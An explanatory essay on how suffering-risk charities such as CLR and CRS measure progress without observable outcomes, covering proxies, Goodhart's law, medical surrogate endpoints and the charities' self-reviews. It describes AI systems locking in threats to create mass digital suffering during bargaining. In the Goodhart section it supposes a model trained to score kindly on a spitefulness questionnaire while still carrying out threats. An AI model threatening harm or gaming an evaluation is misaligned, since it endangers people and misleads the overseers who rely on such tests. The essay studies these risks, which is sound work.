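# How suffering-risk research judges its progress when outcomes cannot be observed

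## S-risk research and why its results cannot be observed

Suffering-risk (s-risk) research is the study of how the future might contain suffering on an astronomical scale and what people could do now to make that less likely. It developed in the 2010s, mostly inside a few small charities, and draws on moral philosophy and game theory as much as on computer science.

Charities that work on s-risks cannot check their progress as most charities can, by looking at the thing they set out to change. They are trying to prevent a future catastrophe that will probably never happen, whether or not anyone works on it, so they have to judge their progress by something else.

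### S-risks and expected suffering

The usual definition comes from David Althaus and Lukas Gloor, who wrote in 2016 that s-risks are “risks of events that bring about suffering in cosmically significant amounts”. DiGiovanni explains in *Beginner’s guide to reducing s-risks* that “significant” means large relative to expected future suffering, counting only suffering that intelligent life from Earth may have some control over. Even a famine that killed millions would fall far short of this threshold.

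Expected suffering is calculated by multiplying the amount of suffering in each possible future by the probability one gives to that future, then adding up the results. If there were only two futures, a 99% likely one with 1 unit of suffering and a 1% likely one with 1,000 units, expected suffering would be 0.99 plus 10, or 10.99 units, and about 91% of it would come from the unlikely future. DiGiovanni grants that the worst s-risks seem much less likely than human extinction, but that alone does not settle whether they matter, because an unlikely future can account for most of the expected suffering. But numbers like the 1% and the 1,000 units are judgements, and no one has a record of past astronomical catastrophes from which to estimate a frequency.

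Some s-risks would be side effects, such as a future civilisation using sentient digital minds for computing without caring how they fare. Others could arise without any agent causing them, such as the suffering of wild animals on other planets. Much of the research has focused on deliberate harm, particularly harm that AI systems might do in a conflict with one another.

DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* describes a simple version of such a conflict. Two AI systems dispute a resource, and each can credibly commit to a demand, for instance by handing the negotiation to a successor with fixed instructions that the other side can inspect. Each instructs its successor to demand 60%. Because verifying the other side's commitment takes time, both can lock in their demands before either finds out, and the demands then add up to 120% of the resource.

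A threat is most effective when it targets what the other side cares about. If the people behind one system care about suffering, an effective threat against them is to create a great deal of it, for example by running enormous numbers of digital minds in agony. If neither successor system can back down and bargaining fails, both carry out the threats they committed to. This can cause vast suffering even though neither system had suffering as a goal and both would have done better with a compromise.

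### The organisations

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a British charity, is the older of the two organisations with the fullest records. Its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2022* (2022) traces it to a student group that started in Switzerland in 2011. For most of that decade it was called the Foundational Research Institute (FRI). The EA Forum's *Center on Long-Term Risk* gives July 2013 as its founding date. According to Gloor's *Our Mission*, FRI published essays and academic articles, made grants, and advised “individuals and policymakers”. Its researchers coined the term “risks of astronomical suffering” in 2016.

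The Foundational Research Institute (FRI) was part of the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF), named after the movement that tries to work out by evidence and argument how to do the most good. EAF had worked on development aid, farm animals, wild animals, and fundraising among professional poker players. By the end of 2019 it had narrowed its mission to s-risks, with most of its research on conflict between advanced AI systems. Its stated reason was that strategic threats against altruistic values “may be among the largest sources of expected suffering”. It also wanted a new name, because its staff had come to find FRI's name too grandiose for the work and people kept confusing EAF with the Centre for Effective Altruism. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) took its present name in March 2020 and became an independent charity at the end of 2021, according to its *About us* page.

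The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) produces research and trains researchers. Its *Research* page lists 140 outputs, the earliest from 2009, two years before the student group. CLR currently does experimental work on personas, which are bundles of correlated traits, such as spitefulness or honesty, that a language model can display. It also does mostly conceptual work on ways for AI systems to bargain without disaster. CLR's *Summer Update 2026* (2026) reports that eight research fellows joined for the summer and that a four-week online course on bargaining was scheduled for August.

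The audience has changed along with the work. EAF focused on persuading people who already cared about the long-term future to make s-risks an established priority. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *2025 Plans* focuses on reaching AI safety researchers, AI safety institutes, and the companies that build the most capable models, because many promising technical measures would require these groups' involvement.

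Tobias Baumann and Magnus Vinding founded the Center for Reducing Suffering (CRS) in 2020, according to the EA Forum's *Center for Reducing Suffering*. Baumann also sat on CLR's board in 2022. CRS is more philosophical than CLR. According to the Center for Reducing Suffering's *About us*, it aims to develop ethical views that put special weight on reducing suffering and to work out what people who hold such views should do in practice. It publishes free books and essays, and in 2024 it ran its first fellowship, an introduction to s-risks. The Center for Reducing Suffering (2025) reported a usual yearly budget of around $125,000 and a staff of seven, many of them part-time. By comparison, EAF had budgeted $994,000 for 2020.

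The Center for Reducing Suffering (CRS) addresses movements more than companies. Its *Strategic plan* identifies effective altruists and animal advocates as the interested parties, who would ideally adopt its suggestions as their own priorities. CRS also plans to leave future “suffering reducers” better informed and better organised. It remains agnostic about how best to influence advanced AI. One of its recent projects is an essay contest on space expansion.

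### From research to less suffering

A theory of change is the chain of steps by which an activity is supposed to lead to an outcome. The guide *Theories of Change* recommends publishing it with the assumptions it depends on and one's confidence in them. CRS does this with an interactive chart, last updated in December 2025. Clicking on an arrow shows the reasoning and confidence level for that link.

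CLR describes its own chain in prose. Its researchers identify threats and possible remedies, evaluate the remedies, and then argue for including them in AI development. The remedies it has worked on longest concern bargaining. A safe Pareto improvement (SPI) is a change in how agents bargain that leaves all of them better off whatever their original strategies were. A surrogate goal, which is one kind of SPI, is an extra goal that designers give an AI agent so that opponents aim their threats at something harmless instead of at what the agent's principal, the person or group it acts for, cares about. With a surrogate goal as the remedy, the chain runs like this:

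1. Researchers describe a way in which future AI systems could cause astronomical suffering, such as two systems carrying out threats after a failed negotiation.
2. They devise a change to AI systems that would prevent it or make it less terrible, here a surrogate goal.
3. They check, by argument and by experiments on present-day models, whether the change would work and whether it could do harm.
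4. They persuade the people who train AI systems to adopt it. DiGiovanni's agenda includes a written “pitch” to technical staff at AI companies for this purpose.
5. A developer builds the change in, and it survives into later systems, the ones powerful enough to cause the catastrophe.
6. One of those later systems lands in the dangerous situation and, because of the change, causes less suffering than it would have caused without it.

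Only the last step reduces any suffering. The first four happen in offices, in papers and on video calls, where anyone invited can observe them. The fifth is at best partly observable, because a developer may announce a change, but nobody can yet tell whether it will last through many generations of models.

The chain is also hard to build by reasoning backwards from the outcome. The Center on Long-Term Risk's (CLR's) *Model Persona Research Agenda* acknowledges that CLR's researchers have no access to the future systems that worry them, and that no single path to catastrophe stands out as especially likely. CLR therefore chooses research that would plausibly be useful across many scenarios. That is sensible, but the route from any one paper to step 6 becomes harder to trace.

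### Why outcome feedback is missing

Outcome feedback is information about whether the thing one wanted to change did change after one acted. A cook, for example, gets it within an hour. CRS lists the "lack of reliable feedback loops" among the basic difficulties of its work, and for s-risks there is almost no such feedback.

The results of s-risk research cannot be observed partly because they lie so far in the future. The AI systems in the scenario do not exist yet, and the worst suffering might come long after they are built, once a civilisation has spread through space. Researchers who succeed today may die before anyone could observe their success.

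Waiting would not solve the problem, because the event is improbable to begin with. If nothing terrible happens, that is what nearly everyone expected anyway. Researchers also cannot improve by trial and error, as aircraft designers do when they study a crash and change the next aeroplane. Many of the s-risks that DiGiovanni discusses involve lock-in, a state of the world that, once entered, lasts for a very long time or for ever. Such an event happens at most once, so researchers would have no later case in which to apply what they learned from it. They also cannot compare how this century goes with how it would have gone if CLR had never existed.

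Suppose a catastrophe has a 1% chance of happening, and successful research would lower that to 0.9%. This would be a great achievement, since it would remove a tenth of the expected suffering from that source. The probability of seeing no catastrophe is 0.991 if the research succeeded and 0.990 if it did nothing. Seeing no catastrophe therefore favours success by a ratio of about 1.001, so someone who began 50% confident that the research had succeeded should move to 50.03%.

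A larger effect would be almost as hard to detect. If the research had eliminated the 1% risk, the ratio would be 1 to 0.99, and the same person's confidence that it worked would rise only from 50% to 50.25%. Even a catastrophe would be weak evidence that the research had failed, because it is 90% as likely if the research cut the risk to 0.9% as it is if the research did nothing. The person's confidence would fall only from 50% to about 47%.

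A health charity, by contrast, can measure its results. In 2025 Evidence Action piloted malaria prevention in two Nigerian states, giving school-age children full courses of antimalarial drugs at set intervals. According to Evidence Action's *2025 in review*, earlier evidence indicates that the approach can reduce malaria by 40–50%. If, for example, a fifth of untreated children carry the parasite and treatment lowers this by 45%, to 11%, a simple trial with about 250 children in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, at the usual 5% risk of a false positive. Such a charity can also estimate how many deaths it has averted by comparing deaths in places with and without its programme, although it can't identify which children would have died.

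Detecting a fall from 1% to 0.9% would require about 150,000 worlds in each group by the same formula, but we have only one world, and it can be in only one group.

The work may still be worthwhile. In the discussion of the Center on Long-Term Risk's *2023 Fundraiser*, a donor worried that a gift might turn out to have been for nothing. A reply said it would still have made a difference “ex-ante in expectation”, judged by the probabilities at the time of giving. This is right as a point about decisions under uncertainty; people do not regret buying fire insurance when their house doesn't burn down. But an insurer can look up how often houses burn, while the donor has to take both the 1% and the 0.9% on trust, and the gift's entire expected effect is the difference between them.

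S-risk organisations therefore judge their progress by four proxies, which are observable things used in place of an outcome they cannot observe. The first is publications, meaning the papers, essays and books an organisation puts out and how reviewers and readers receive them. The second is researchers trained and placed, meaning the people who go through its fellowships and courses and then take relevant jobs. The third is adoption by AI developers, which happens when a company puts one of the organisation's ideas, such as surrogate goals, into its models or policies. The fourth is influence on other research, which happens when scientists elsewhere take up its questions, concepts or methods. All four belong to steps 1 to 5 of the chain, and any of them can improve while step 6 stays the same or even gets worse. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025) acknowledges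 that the organisation's interventions could backfire.

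## When a proxy tells you something about the outcome

A proxy tracks the outcome if learning that the proxy rose should raise a reasonable estimate of how much expected suffering fell. A charity can use such a proxy without observing the fall, but it needs grounds for thinking that a higher reading goes with a larger fall. Those grounds can come from argument, experiments or experience in other fields. If the estimate should stay the same whatever the proxy does, the proxy is not evidence of progress, though it may be useful for other reasons. A well-reviewed paper, for example, can help a charity raise money even if it never changes how any AI system works.

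A proxy can raise the estimate only if it is linked to the outcome, meaning that a change in one affects the other. Many philosophers may cite a paper on bargaining between AI systems, but the paper has no such link if nobody who trains AI systems ever learns what is in it.

The gain must also be one that would not have happened anyway. If a company's own engineers would have invented surrogate goals a month later, the charity only brought the invention forward by a month. The same reasoning applies to a research fellow who would have entered the field without the fellowship.

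Finally, the effect has to be in the right direction, and surrogate goals can leave little room for error. In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) describe a surrogate goal that makes an AI agent care as much about an opponent burning $100 as about the opponent spending $100 on advertisements against the agent's owner. The two concerns have to be equally strong because opponents would have a reason to make more threats if the agent gave in more readily to threats to burn money than to threats against its owner, and would go back to threatening the owner if it gave in less readily. The Center on Long-Term Risk spent part of 2025 working out when efforts to promote safe Pareto improvements might undermine them.

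### A chain with invented numbers

Every number in this example is invented. A charity publishes a paper that proposes a change in how AI systems bargain. The chance that a developer reads the paper is 0.2. If the developer reads it, the chance that they adopt the idea is 0.1. If they adopt it, the chance that they would not have done so without the paper is 0.3. Multiplying these gives the paper a 0.006 chance, or 6 in 1,000, of changing what the developer builds.

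In those 6 cases the idea may lower expected suffering by one unit, raise it by one unit, or leave it unchanged. Suppose it helps with probability 0.2 and harms with probability 0.1. The net value of a changed system is then 0.1 units, and the paper is worth 0.006 × 0.1 = 0.0006 units when it comes out.

Now suppose that the probability of harm is 0.25 and leave everything else alone. The net value of a changed system becomes −0.05 units and the paper is worth −0.0003. It has the same chance of finding a reader and the same chance of adoption, so the charity's annual review would look identical. This is how the estimate should move as good news comes in:

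| What the charity has learned | Value if harm has probability 0.1 | Value if harm has probability 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| The paper is out | 0.0006 | −0.0003 |
| A developer has read it | 0.003 | −0.0015 |
| The developer has adopted the idea | 0.03 | −0.015 |
| It would not have adopted it otherwise | 0.1 | −0.05 |

In the middle column, the proxies track the outcome very well, and news of adoption multiplies the estimate by fifty. The news raises the estimate by the same factor in the right-hand column, but there it is bad news for the charity.

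Mistakes about readers, adoption or what would have happened anyway change the size of the estimate but not its sign. The sign depends only on whether harm is more likely than help, which here means whether the probability of harm is above or below 0.2. Someone who can say only that this probability lies between 0.1 and 0.25 can't determine the sign. Publications and adoption don't help narrow that range, because they come earlier in the chain.

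### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

Medical researchers face a milder version of this problem. A surrogate endpoint (unrelated to surrogate goals) is a measurement that stands in for how a patient feels, functions or survives. Blood pressure can stand in for strokes, and tumour size for survival. Surrogates make trials shorter, smaller and cheaper. Estimates of the share of trials that use one as the main outcome range from 20% to 78%, depending on the disease and the definition (Manyara, Davies and colleagues, 2024, *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*).

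It is tempting to accept any measurement that correlates with the outcome. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials*, asked for much more. A measurement counts as a surrogate only if a test of whether the treatment affects it is also a valid test of whether the treatment affects the true outcome. Prentice turned this into a condition on rates:

λ(t; S, x) = λ(t; S)

Here λ is the rate at which patients die (or suffer whatever the true outcome is) at time t, S is the history of the surrogate up to then, and x is the treatment they received. The condition holds if patients with the same S die at the same rate whichever treatment they received, so the treatment's whole effect on death has to pass through the surrogate. The surrogate must also carry some information about the risk of death. Tumour shrinkage fails as a surrogate if a drug shrinks tumours but also poisons some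 patients, because the poisoning affects their risk of death without acting through the tumour.

So no measurement is a surrogate for all purposes. Prentice noted that blood pressure might work as a surrogate when comparing two blood-pressure drugs, but probably not when comparing two cholesterol drugs.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) is the best-known case of a surrogate failing. After a heart attack, many patients have extra heartbeats that start in the heart's lower chambers. Earlier studies had found that patients with more of these beats were more likely to die, so doctors prescribed drugs to suppress the extra beats. By 1989 more than 200,000 Americans were taking encainide or flecainide, two of these drugs, according to manufacturers' estimates reported in *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (Maloney, 1989).

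CAST tested whether the drugs saved lives. The investigators recruited 2,309 heart-attack survivors who had at least six extra beats an hour and few or no symptoms, and first tried the drugs on all of them. One of three drugs suppressed the extra beats in 1,727 patients. Only these patients entered the main comparison, so the proxy had already responded to treatment in everyone compared. The investigators randomly assigned them to the drug or a placebo, and neither patients nor doctors knew which.

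According to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), 56 of the 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide had died after an average of ten months, compared with 22 of the 725 taking a placebo. That is 7.7% compared with 3.0%, or about one extra death for every 22 people treated. The investigators stopped that part of the trial. They later stopped the follow-up trial of the third drug, moricizine, partly because too many patients died in their first two weeks on it.

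In CAST, patients with more extra heartbeats did die more often, and the placebo group showed what would have happened without the drugs. Yet the drugs reduced extra beats and increased deaths. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox, which *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* defines as a treatment that improves the surrogate and worsens the outcome even though the two normally go together. It can happen when a treatment also affects the outcome other than through the surrogate. Antiarrhythmic drugs can themselves cause dangerous rhythms, though nobody knew in 1989 exactly why the patients had died.

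The surrogate could also fail to reflect real benefits. Beta blockers, another class of heart drug, had improved survival in such patients, but as Maloney noted, apparently not by suppressing extra beats. A doctor who judged drugs only by their effect on extra beats could have passed over beta blockers and prescribed a drug that increased deaths.

Medicine can catch such errors because patients' deaths eventually become known. *Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment and reimbursement of treatments* (Taylor, Heerspink and colleagues, 2025) sets out three levels of evidence for a surrogate. The lowest is that the surrogate plausibly lies on the path from disease to outcome. The next is that patients with better surrogate readings have better outcomes. The highest, which matters most to the agencies that decide what health systems pay for, is evidence from randomised trials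 that treatments with larger effects on the surrogate also have larger effects on the outcome.

The rate at which kidneys lose their filtering capacity passes this last test. Kidney failure can take 10 to 20 years to develop, so trials need a substitute that can be measured sooner. Researchers pooled individual patient data from 66 randomised trials and compared each treatment's effect on the three-year rate of decline with its effect on kidney failure and other signs of severe decline. The effect on the rate of decline accounted for 97% of the variation in the effect on those outcomes.

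This much evidence is unusual even in medicine. *Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment* examined 18 appraisals of cancer treatments by NICE, the body that advises on which treatments the health service in England should fund. The appraisals discussed 37 surrogates. Eleven had support from randomised trials, 7 from observational studies and 12 from clinical opinion. The other 7 had no supporting evidence.

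S-risk research can reach only the lowest level, because the cases needed for the higher levels don't exist. The next level requires cases in which someone recorded both the proxy and the eventual suffering, and the highest requires many interventions with known final effects.

It is still useful to ask whether a proxy meets Prentice's condition. Suppose a charity campaigns for surrogate goals and judges the campaign by how many developers adopt them. Adoption is a good proxy only if the campaign affects future suffering through adoption alone, and not also by, for example, teaching many people how effective threats against AI systems can be.

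### Goodhart's law

A proxy that tracks the outcome today may stop doing so once people start working to raise it. In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse when someone uses them for control. S-risk charities do set targets for proxies. The Center on Long-Term Risk aimed to be known as a leader in one area of research by the end of 2025, and planned to put most of its research effort into work that outsiders could readily assess. It chose the area for its relevance to s-risks, which gives some protection against this problem, but a reputation can grow for reasons unrelated to relevance.

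*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways the relationship between a proxy and a goal breaks down. The s-risk examples below are hypothetical.

Regressional Goodhart is the mildest variant and affects every imperfect proxy. If a score equals true value plus random error, the highest-scoring projects will tend to have both high value and errors in their favor. A funder who backs the top-scoring s-risk proposal should therefore expect it to be worse than its score. If true value and error follow bell curves with equal variance, a proposal that scores 10 points above average is, on average, only 5 points better than the mean. If the error has three times the variance, it is 2.5 points better. *Embedded Agency* (2019), which gives the example of picking basketball players by height alone, calls this the easiest variant to beat, since Bayesian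 statistics gives the correction. But the correction requires knowing how large the errors are, and funders normally learn that by comparing old scores with results, which an s-risk funder cannot observe.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when someone pushes a proxy to extreme values, where nobody has checked whether it still tracks the outcome. Suppose that among ordinary language models, those with lower scores on a spitefulness questionnaire also behave less spitefully. A developer who trains a model until its score is almost zero has gone beyond the range of scores in which anyone observed this pattern. The model may have learned to give kind answers on questionnaires but still carry out threats.

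Causal Goodhart arises when someone changes the proxy directly and this has no effect on the goal. A charity might notice that AI companies whose policies mention s-risks are also more careful about conflict between AI systems, probably because some of their staff worry about both. If the charity then persuades another company to add a paragraph on s-risks, it changes the policy without making anyone there worry more. Manheim and Garrabrant compare this to a teacher who changes the pupils' grades.

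Adversarial Goodhart requires a second party with its own goals. In the standard story, which may not be true, the British authorities in India paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money. If s-risk charities publicly praised every developer that adopted surrogate goals, a developer that wanted the praise could adopt a version that requires no sacrifice and has no effect in a real negotiation. Grant applicants could likewise describe their existing work as s-risk research.

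*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that "adversarial" is too broad to be much use as a category, and that the regressional variant hardly resembles what Goodhart described. Both objections have some merit. Manheim and Garrabrant say that the second party can work through any of the other mechanisms. Still, the category reminds a charity that developers and applicants will read its criteria too.

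Optimizing for a proxy can be useless or harmful. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call these the weak and strong forms of Goodhart's law. They prove that which one applies depends on how the gap between proxy and goal is distributed. If very large gaps are common enough (a "long tail"), optimizing harder for the proxy can make the outcome worse. Nobody has measured the gap for any s-risk proxy, but a long tail would not be surprising because s-risk research concerns rare futures with extreme amounts of suffering. An intervention that looks slightly good in most futures could be terrible in a few.

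### What can stand in for validation

A charity that cannot observe final outcomes can still gather evidence on single links in the chain leading to them. Oesterheld and colleagues, for example, tested whether a language model can treat a surrogate threat exactly as it would an ordinary one, using 101 scenarios that GPT-4 drafted and they corrected. In one scenario, a fraudulent company tells a restaurant owner to buy a directory listing or it will spread damaging rumours. In the surrogate version, the company threatens to burn the same amount of its own money instead. The researchers ran each scenario 20 times and compared how often the model gave in.

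Instructing a model to adopt the surrogate goal worked poorly. Fine-tuning (further training on examples) and a three-step procedure both worked well. In the procedure's three separate prompts, the model checks whether the scenario contains a surrogate threat, rewrites the threat as an ordinary one, and makes a decision based only on the rewritten text. The last prompt contains nothing about the surrogate goal, so the model cannot refuse on the grounds that the threat is harmless.

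The researchers also looked for side effects, such as a model going out of its way to stop money burning when no one is making a threat. In such situations, the three-step procedure shifted the models' behaviour by at most 1–5%, and fine-tuning shifted it by about 9%. The simple instruction shifted it by more than 10% when the model had to answer without reasoning first.

This is evidence that designers can build the surrogate goals they describe. But it comes from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which are several generations old, and the researchers had to adjust their prompts because some models never gave in to any threat and others gave in to pointless ones. More importantly, the threateners were characters in a text. A surrogate goal protects no one unless a real opponent believes in it and redirects its threat, and the experiment did not test that. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest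 that later work could measure how much other agents extract with each kind of threat.

The value of a result like this depends on which number in the chain it changes. If it raised the probability of helping from 0.2 to 0.3, with harm still at 0.1, the invented paper's value would double to 0.0012 units. A finding that developers are twice as likely to adopt such ideas would also double it. But if the probability of harm were 0.25, the finding about adoption would double the damage.

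CAST exposed a deeper weakness of checking links one at a time, which is that it can miss effects outside the chain. The doctors who prescribed encainide had evidence for the links in their chain: a heart attack damages the heart, a damaged heart produces extra beats, extra beats can turn into a fatal rhythm, and the drug stops extra beats. But they lacked evidence about other ways the drug could affect survival.

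*How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* describes a dispute about what the case shows. The philosopher Jeremy Howick uses it to argue that statistics on outcomes are a better guide than reasoning about mechanisms. Bennett Holman replies that the drug companies' financial interests had distorted the research, so the case does not discredit reasoning about mechanisms in general. If Howick is right, an s-risk charity lacks the better kind of evidence. If Holman is right, reasoning about mechanisms may be sound when the people who do it have no stake in the answer, but the charity is usually judging its own work.

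The other substitute is to draw an analogy with a field where outcomes are known. A charity could check how often another industry adopted safety measures that outsiders proposed, and how often those measures then prevented accidents. This would at least replace an invented probability with an observed frequency. Medicine is also such a field, and CAST showed that a proxy can fail to predict the outcome despite a plausible mechanism and a strong correlation.

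Analogies quickly become less reliable as the cases grow less alike, however, even within medicine. A fall in LDL cholesterol is a valid surrogate for fewer cardiovascular deaths when the drug is a statin, but Taylor and colleagues report that it seems to predict them less well for fibrates, which also change blood fats. CAST enrolled people who had had a heart attack between six days and two years earlier, and *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that cardiologists later applied its result to many other heart conditions without direct evidence. A charity that borrows a success rate from aviation safety for its work on bargaining between future AI systems is relying on a much more distant analogy, and no later trial will correct it.

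## How the organisations review their own work

Without such a trial, an s-risk charity has to look for its own mistakes. CLR has changed how it does this several times since 2019.

### CLR's reviews since 2019

At the end of 2019 the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF), CLR's predecessor, announced that it would judge the coming year by a set of “deliberately vague performance questions”. It took the idea from GiveWell, a charity evaluator that also publishes evaluations of itself. The first answers appeared a year later in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Plans for 2021 & Review of 2020*. In substance, the four questions were:

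1. Is the organisation becoming a research group that will have an outsized effect on other research and on the people who shape the future?
2. Has its work led to research progress, in-house or elsewhere, that helps reduce s-risks?
3. Has it communicated its research to its target audience, and has that audience engaged with the ideas?
4. Is it healthy, with an effective board, staff in suitable roles, adequate reserves, reliable policies and appropriate evaluation of its work?

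Vague questions are a weak test because an organisation can nearly always find something to say in answer, but precise targets would probably have served EAF worse. It had given its researchers a long list of topics, from game theory to the politics of AI, and expected them to cover only a small part of it. A target of, say, ten papers would have pushed them towards the topics that yield papers fastest. A target for progress on the published research agenda would have excluded CLR's 2020 work on malevolent leaders, which lay outside the agenda and opened a new area of research.

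Only the second question is about the outcome, and nobody can answer it by observation. In 2020 CLR answered it by describing what its researchers had come to think, for example that AI developers could make failed bargains less likely by coordinating on certain features of their systems. This is progress in understanding, but whether it “helps reduce s-risks” depends on all the later steps in the chain. A year later CLR asked instead whether it had made “relevant” research progress, which its staff were in a better position to judge.

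In 2020 CLR put the questions to its whole team and used the answers to write an overall assessment. It judged that it had mostly built capacity and made internal progress, and had done less to spread its research. It noted that all its systematic reviewing was internal, and planned to ask outside experts about the quality and impact of its work, possibly through surveys, interviews and close assessment of particular pieces of research.

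In its *Plans for 2022 & Review of 2021*, the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) wrote, “We currently do not conduct any systematic evaluation of our research”, and added that this was not ideal. It blamed a lack of capacity and its own “idiosyncratic priorities”. More staff could fix the lack of capacity, but not the difficulty created by unusual priorities. A game theorist at a university can check a proof about bargaining, but has no professional reason to know whether the proof matters for astronomical suffering. Most of the people who have thought hard about that question work at CLR or know people who do.

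Senior staff wrote the 2021 assessments and acknowledged how little evidence they had. They thought CLR had made research progress "as far as we can tell". They also believed that more people now cared about s-risks, but they based this on impressions rather than data. They judged that CLR's best candidate interventions were either indirect, such as doing more research, or not yet robust enough to put into practice. This last judgement is more informative than a list of papers, because a donor can learn from it whether CLR had anything ready to use.

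By the end of 2022, the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) was reviewing its research by submitting articles to journals and conferences and asking relevant outside researchers to comment on drafts. It used surveys and interviews to review its fellowships and events. In 2021 it had asked whether it had received positive feedback, but in 2022 it asked what feedback it had received. The new wording allowed for unfavourable answers, and some of the answers were unfavourable. A series of forum posts on when technical work could reduce conflict between AI systems "didn't get much engagement", and most of the research that the team behind the posts did that year had not reached its intended readers. CLR deliberately keeps much of its research private, and it conceded that this makes an informative public review difficult.

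The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual report and financial statements* for 2023 describes this procedure in almost the same words. An independent auditor signed off on its accounts, but the auditor's opinion does not cover the trustees' description of what CLR achieved. Auditors read that part only to check whether it conflicts with the accounts or with what they learned during the audit. Donors can therefore be fairly confident that CLR spent about £2.0 million on charitable activities in 2023, but the audit gives no such assurance about what the money achieved.

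For 2025, the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) aimed to build a reputation for leadership in one research area, a goal discussed earlier as one that Goodhart's law could undermine. It planned to choose the area in the first quarter, based on how tractable the work was, how well it suited the team and how many outsiders might collaborate. Unlike the vague questions, this goal had a deadline, but CLR did not specify whose opinion would count or how it would measure that opinion. Its review of the year reported wide interest in its work on personas, including follow-up studies by OpenAI and Anthropic, but did not say whether it had met the goal. There is a decent case that it had, though one could also argue that a single popular line of work does not make CLR a leader.

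The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) last updated its *Transparency* page in October 2026, and the latest review listed there is the one for 2025. That review, from December 2025, has no section on evaluation, and CLR's summer 2026 update is mainly a list of outputs and news. An earlier version of the *Transparency* page opened with a commitment to “learning from its mistakes”, which the October 2026 version does not include.

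### CRS's reports and the plans that slipped

The Center for Reducing Suffering (CRS) publishes simpler reviews. Its *Year in Review 2022* presents two new books and a selection of articles, accounts for about £102,000 of spending, and asks for $100,000. It describes "huge progress" and offers the output itself as evidence. The next year's review follows the same pattern, with podcasts and conferences among the activities, and again asks for $100,000. *CRS Fundraiser 2024* adds the first fellowship and thousands of distributed books, and asks for $150,000. *CRS Fundraiser 2025*, the most recent of these texts, devotes most of its space to plans for 2026 and asks for $200,000.

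CRS does not compare its results with the previous year's plans in these texts, but readers can make that comparison, and they can do the same for CLR.

| Plan | What the organisation later reported | Did it acknowledge a shortfall? |
|---|---|---|
| CLR: have outside experts assess its work in 2021 | No systematic evaluation of research | Yes |
| CLR: review all its policies in 2022 | Not done, for lack of staff | Yes |
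| CLR: hire three researchers in 2025 | One new researcher | No |
| CRS: register as a charity in 2023 | Registration as a UK charity among the plans for 2025 | No |
| CRS: run two fellowships in 2025 | Applications open for one of them at the end of the year | No |
| CRS: publish the book *Compassionate Purpose* in 2025 | Publication due early in 2026 | No |

These delays are ordinary, especially for an organisation as small as CRS, but a supporter who read only the latest appeal would not learn about them.

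### Who judges, and who is reading

Staff wrote all of these assessments. CLR also has a board of trustees that regularly reviews its strategy. Of the five trustees at the end of 2023, one had led CLR until 2020, another had been its director of operations until that June, and a third, Tobias Baumann, had co-founded CRS. Trustees with these backgrounds can spot a weak plan faster than an outsider could, but they are unlikely to question whether s-risks deserve the effort.

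A funder can also check an organisation's work, because it can stop paying. In 2021 the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) depended heavily on a new foundation, the Center for Emerging Risk Research, and warned that it might struggle to keep operating at the same level without that support. CLR staff were also advising the foundation on its grants, so the foundation's continued support was weak evidence that anyone independent had reviewed CLR's research and approved of it.

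CLR also uses its reviews to raise money, which gives it a reason to pick flattering facts. It sought $750,000 in its 2022 review. Jesse Clifton, then its executive director, attached a $770,000 appeal to the 2023 review, and the 2025 review came with a request for $400,000.

It isn't clear how far the need for money has made the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) less candid about its work. CLR wrote its 2022 review during a funding crisis, after cutting the next year's budget by 30% and asking staff to take voluntary pay cuts. Despite this pressure, it reported weak engagement and a backlog of unwritten ideas. It also included a lukewarm testimonial from Nate Soares, who ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an older AI safety organisation. Soares was glad that someone was doing CLR's job, but had seen only “small amounts” of progress and thought the staff spent effort on obvious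 dead ends. The other three testimonials were warmer, but two came from a former CLR researcher and a former CLR fellow.

Since then the reviews have become shorter and less self-critical. CLR introduced its 2023 and 2025 reviews as brief overviews. Fundraising may be part of the reason, but CLR may also have lacked the people to write anything longer, since both its executive director and its research director left in 2025.

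CLR has recorded failures. EAF's 2019 review had a section on mistakes with seven entries. The first was that staff were happy with their internal drafts but had fallen short of their goals for written research that they could publish or at least show to peers. Two years later, CLR reported that illness had slowed its work on malevolence, and that it had mostly found grants to recommend through people it already knew instead of investigating whole areas systematically.

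Nearly all of these are failures to write, hire, organise or finish something. CLR did not report in any of these reviews that a line of research had rested on a mistake, or that an idea it once promoted would probably have increased suffering. It has worked on such speculative questions for more than a decade, so it has very likely made some errors of that kind, but staff will not easily find them by reviewing the year's outputs.

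### Asking the intended users

A research organisation can ask the people it hopes to influence whether it has influenced them. In 2019, Rethink Priorities, which studies animal welfare and long-term risks among other causes, wrote to 110 funders and other decision-makers, and 47 responded. Its *2019 impact survey* reports that 27 of the 47 said the research had changed their beliefs. Respondents also credited it with influencing 7 donations, 13 changes in research and 22 other actions, most of which they did not describe. Nobody reported hiring anyone or starting a charity because of it.

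The survey included a test of its own reliability. The 13 topics that respondents could say they had heard of included climate change, on which Rethink Priorities had published nothing. Five people ticked it. An error of that size hardly matters for the two best-known projects, each of which 34 people recognised, but five ticks for an obscure project could all be mistakes. None of the five said that the nonexistent research had changed their beliefs, which is mildly reassuring.

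The 63 people who did not respond are a bigger problem. The true share among everyone contacted could be anywhere from 25%, if the research changed none of these people's beliefs, to 82%, if it changed the beliefs of all 63. Rethink Priorities warned against taking the precise results too seriously, partly because some respondents matter far more than others.

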